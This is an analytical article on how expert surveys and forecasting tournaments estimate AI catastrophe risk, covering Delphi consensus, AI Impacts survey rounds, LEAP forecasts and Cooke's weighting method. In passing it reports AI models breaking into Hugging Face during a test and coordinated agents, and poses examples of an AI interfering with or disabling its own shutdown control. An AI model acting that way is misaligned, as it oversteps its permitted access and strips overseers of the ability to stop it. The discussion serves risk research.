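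NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10 percent chance of AI causing catastrophic harm. The study has no such overall estimate, because the experts rated each risk separately. If their estimates are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5 percent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. The risks overlap and probably occur together, so nobody can calculate the combined chance from the published figures.

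Saeri and colleagues applied their consensus rule only to ratings of which people or organisations are vulnerable and which are responsible, so the study did not establish a consensus on these probabilities. Experts reached consensus most often for extreme ratings. When the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", they reached consensus in 81 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when the median was "moderately vulnerable". For most risks, the experts also agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high level of responsibility.

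The team did not apply the rule to severity, because each expert had given a distribution rather than a single rating. It reports that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Experts were also divided on their greatest concerns, and only 27 percent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether experts who converge have learned anything

Answers in a Delphi study can move closer together because experts learn from one another's reasons, or because they don't want to stand out. The answers can also converge without anyone changing their mind, if people with unusual opinions drop out. Organisers can rule out dropout as the explanation by analysing only the experts who completed every round.

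The direction in which answers move can help show which of the other explanations is right. Suppose ten experts first rate a risk 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the outliers all move to 3 and the median stays at 3, conformity is a plausible explanation. If seven of the experts answer 4 after a comment describes a shutdown test that most of them had not seen, the median rises to 4 and the experts have probably learned something. Readers could look for such patterns in Saeri and colleagues' public data.

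Organisers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that shows a random half of the panel only the histogram and the other half only the written reasons. If people who saw only the histogram moved as far as the other half, they didn't need the reasons to persuade them. Moving towards the median can still be sensible, because the opinions of competent, independent colleagues are evidence.

Smaller individual errors after feedback do not prove that the group has learned, either. The average squared error of a group's members is

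(error of the group's mean)² + variance of the members' estimates.

Suppose the true answer is 10 and two experts estimate 20 and 40. Their average squared error is 500, the sum of the squared error of their mean (400) and the variance of their estimates (100). If both then conform by changing their answers to 30, their average squared error falls to 400, but their mean is still 30, so the group's estimate is no more accurate.

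In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters argued with each other about their forecasts. According to *Assessing near term accuracy*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Yet the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 remained about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, concluded that neither group had persuaded the other much.

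So people do not always converge when they are shown one another's reasons. The tournament does not show that the remaining disagreement was well founded, because people can resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Unlike in a Delphi study, the participants also belonged to two recognisable groups, and people may find it easier to hold out against the other group than against a histogram of their peers' answers.

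### How answers to AI Impacts' survey have changed

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each round of its survey. It conducted the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts give a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

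| Round | Respondents | Date for a 50 percent chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, which gives 2059 for the 2022 round instead of 2060. The date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2116 to 2098.

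Concern about extreme outcomes changed much less at first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", and the median answer to that question was still 5 percent in 2023. In 2024 the median for the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 10 percent, up from 5. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, so the doubling of the median exaggerates the change. Across the three direct questions about extinction, the share of answers that were 10 percent or higher rose from about 47 percent (calculated) to 51 percent.

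Respondents in 2024 were about evenly divided on the pace of development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

Some of these changes may come from differences between the samples. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022, but from five conferences and a journal in 2023 and 2024. The forecast date shifted most between the same two surveys in which the invited group changed most. Comparing the 2022 answers with those of 2023 respondents who had published at the same two conferences would remove that difference.

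The response rate also fell, from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, but removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake. Even if the sampling frame stays the same, the group it represents can change. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at these venues. If these researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, having too few of them in the survey would make the forecast date too late, and the error would grow each year.

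### A delay of 21 months

When AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, the answers were 21 months old and predated several important AI models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that 2025 began without GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The delay was also longer than the 14 months between the third and fourth rounds, when the forecast date moved five years closer. At that rate, it would have moved another seven and a half years closer before anyone outside the project saw the result. Nobody knows whether it did, and the survey does not measure what researchers believed in September 2026.

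Meanwhile, people who wanted recent evidence had to use the previous round. In July 2025 a forum user asked for surveys newer than the 2023 one, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that the 2024 results should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In April 2026 the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave 2047 as the survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence, although AI Impacts had by then held answers pointing to 2042 for more than a year. Organisers could avoid this delay by publishing the basic percentages within weeks and the full analysis later.

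A survey result published late can also look like a reaction to recent news. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A reader who saw AI Impacts' 10 percent median that month might have connected it with these warnings, although the respondents had answered long before the warnings were made.

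### Measuring the effect of the September warnings

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible.

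*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey. Sandle reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, and that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". A single survey cannot show that unease has spread. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, a third of researchers already preferred a slower pace and 72 percent wanted more AI safety research, so unease was widespread well before the warnings.

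The difference between 34 percent in 2024 and more than half in 2026 does not measure the effect of the warnings. The questions and samples differed, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is almost 10 points either way. A lot else happened in the 22 months between the two surveys.

The best baseline would be the same question put to the same people shortly before the warnings. Such a baseline may exist for the risk of catastrophe. Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. If the institute asked the same panellists again, it could measure how much each person's answer had changed.

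Even this comparison could not isolate the effect of the warnings, because panellists might have changed their answers in response to an earlier incident. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and researchers later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated. Only answers from August, after the disclosure and before the resignation, could separate the two effects. A monthly panel could provide them if the organisers had happened to ask the right question that month.

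### Forecasts that events have tested

The persuasion tournament included 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing near term accuracy* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

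The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate on these questions, so the results give no reason to prefer either the experts' estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. Both groups expected too little progress in AI, so combining their forecasts would not have corrected the mistake.

LEAP began in 2025, so its record is shorter. In the April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take humans. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's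 Mythos. This was 84 percent of the way from 1.5 hours to the median forecast, 18 days after the survey opened.

The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panellists may have seen the new result before they answered. A result from one model is also limited evidence. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results in general suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

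The experts' longer forecast implies a considerable slowdown. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. If this happened in mid-2030, the length of task that models can manage would have doubled only about once every three years from its May 2026 level, although a single new model had just doubled it.

| Question in the spring 2026 survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
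|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model will manage eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Change since 2025 in AI's expected impact by 2040 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

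Superforecasters expected faster progress on the METR measure than experts did, and had raised their forecasts of AI's impact more since 2025. People who give low probabilities of extinction therefore do not necessarily expect slow progress. The public expected the slowest progress, and Portfolio.hu reports that it expected slower progress than experts did in 71 percent of LEAP's forecasts. But on relationships, the public agreed with the experts, while superforecasters were less pessimistic.

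Individual forecasts also varied widely. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems. Another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Organisers should keep each person's forecast and score it against the outcome to see who was closer.

They should also score the original forecasts rather than later descriptions of them. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, argues that the institute's summary of an earlier LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but readers can check its claim against the report.

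### Giving accurate experts more weight

Organisers can use a record of each expert's accuracy to weight her other answers. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, she gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being below them.

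These values create four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in them. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the actual share of true answers in a range and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off.

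The cut-off in this invented example is 0.05. The last column gives each expert's probability that a leading AI model will interfere with its own shutdown in a certain test next year.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 82% | 10% |
| Hugo | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 18% | 40% |
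| Ivan | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 0% | 70% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 40 percent, but the weighted average is 15 percent. The organisers check Ivan's narrow ranges and find that they missed 12 true answers, when they should have missed about two. Hugo is also overconfident, but mildly enough that chance is a plausible explanation.

The method weights answers by each expert's measured accuracy, whereas some economists' panels weight them by confidence ratings. Its weakness is that the weights depend on the seed questions. With only 20 of them, luck can have a large influence. More importantly, an expert who is accurate about one subject may not be accurate about another.

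### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Benchmark scores are convenient for seed questions because new ones are published often and are easy to check. But forecasting them tests only part of what someone needs to know to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

Suppose two experts, Jana and Karl, both give a 90 percent chance that AI will soon be able to plan a major cyberattack. For a catastrophe to follow, someone must use that ability or the AI must act on its own, defences must fail, and the damage must spread. The experts give different probabilities to these three steps (all figures are invented):

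Jana: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.5 percent

Karl: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.045 percent.

They would forecast the benchmark equally well, but their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100. If Jana had underestimated the AI's abilities by half, her estimate of catastrophe would only have fallen to 2.25 percent. The finding that experts underestimate AI progress is therefore a reason to expect capable systems sooner, but we can learn little from it about the other three steps.

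*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attempt to connect benchmark scores with harm. In a two-round Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how a model's performance on two benchmarks would change various parts of an attack's risk. For one type of ransomware attack, each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, and the whole process took weeks or months. A risk model like this makes the assumptions visible, but the connection between benchmark scores and harm still comes from expert judgement. An expert's record of predicting benchmark scores would not show whether she is good at judging that connection.

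Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is not a useful test either. Suppose a reader finds the Delphi study's 21.5 percent estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 as credible as an invented estimate of 1 percent. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the reader should favour the lower estimate by only 0.99 to 0.785, or about 56 to 44, because a catastrophe was unlikely under both estimates.

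Organisers can learn more from events that are closer to the harm in question and happen more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists several tournament questions that will have answers by 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will occur, and both experts and superforecasters expected about two. The institute also plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

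To study self-preservation drives, organisers could ask panellists how likely it is that, within a year, an AI system in ordinary commercial use will disable a control meant to shut it down. They could ask separately whether its operators will fail to stop it within a day. If people had forecast such events well, their views on whether humans can control future AI would deserve more weight than the views of people who had only predicted benchmark scores. They could still be wrong about systems far more capable than any they had seen.
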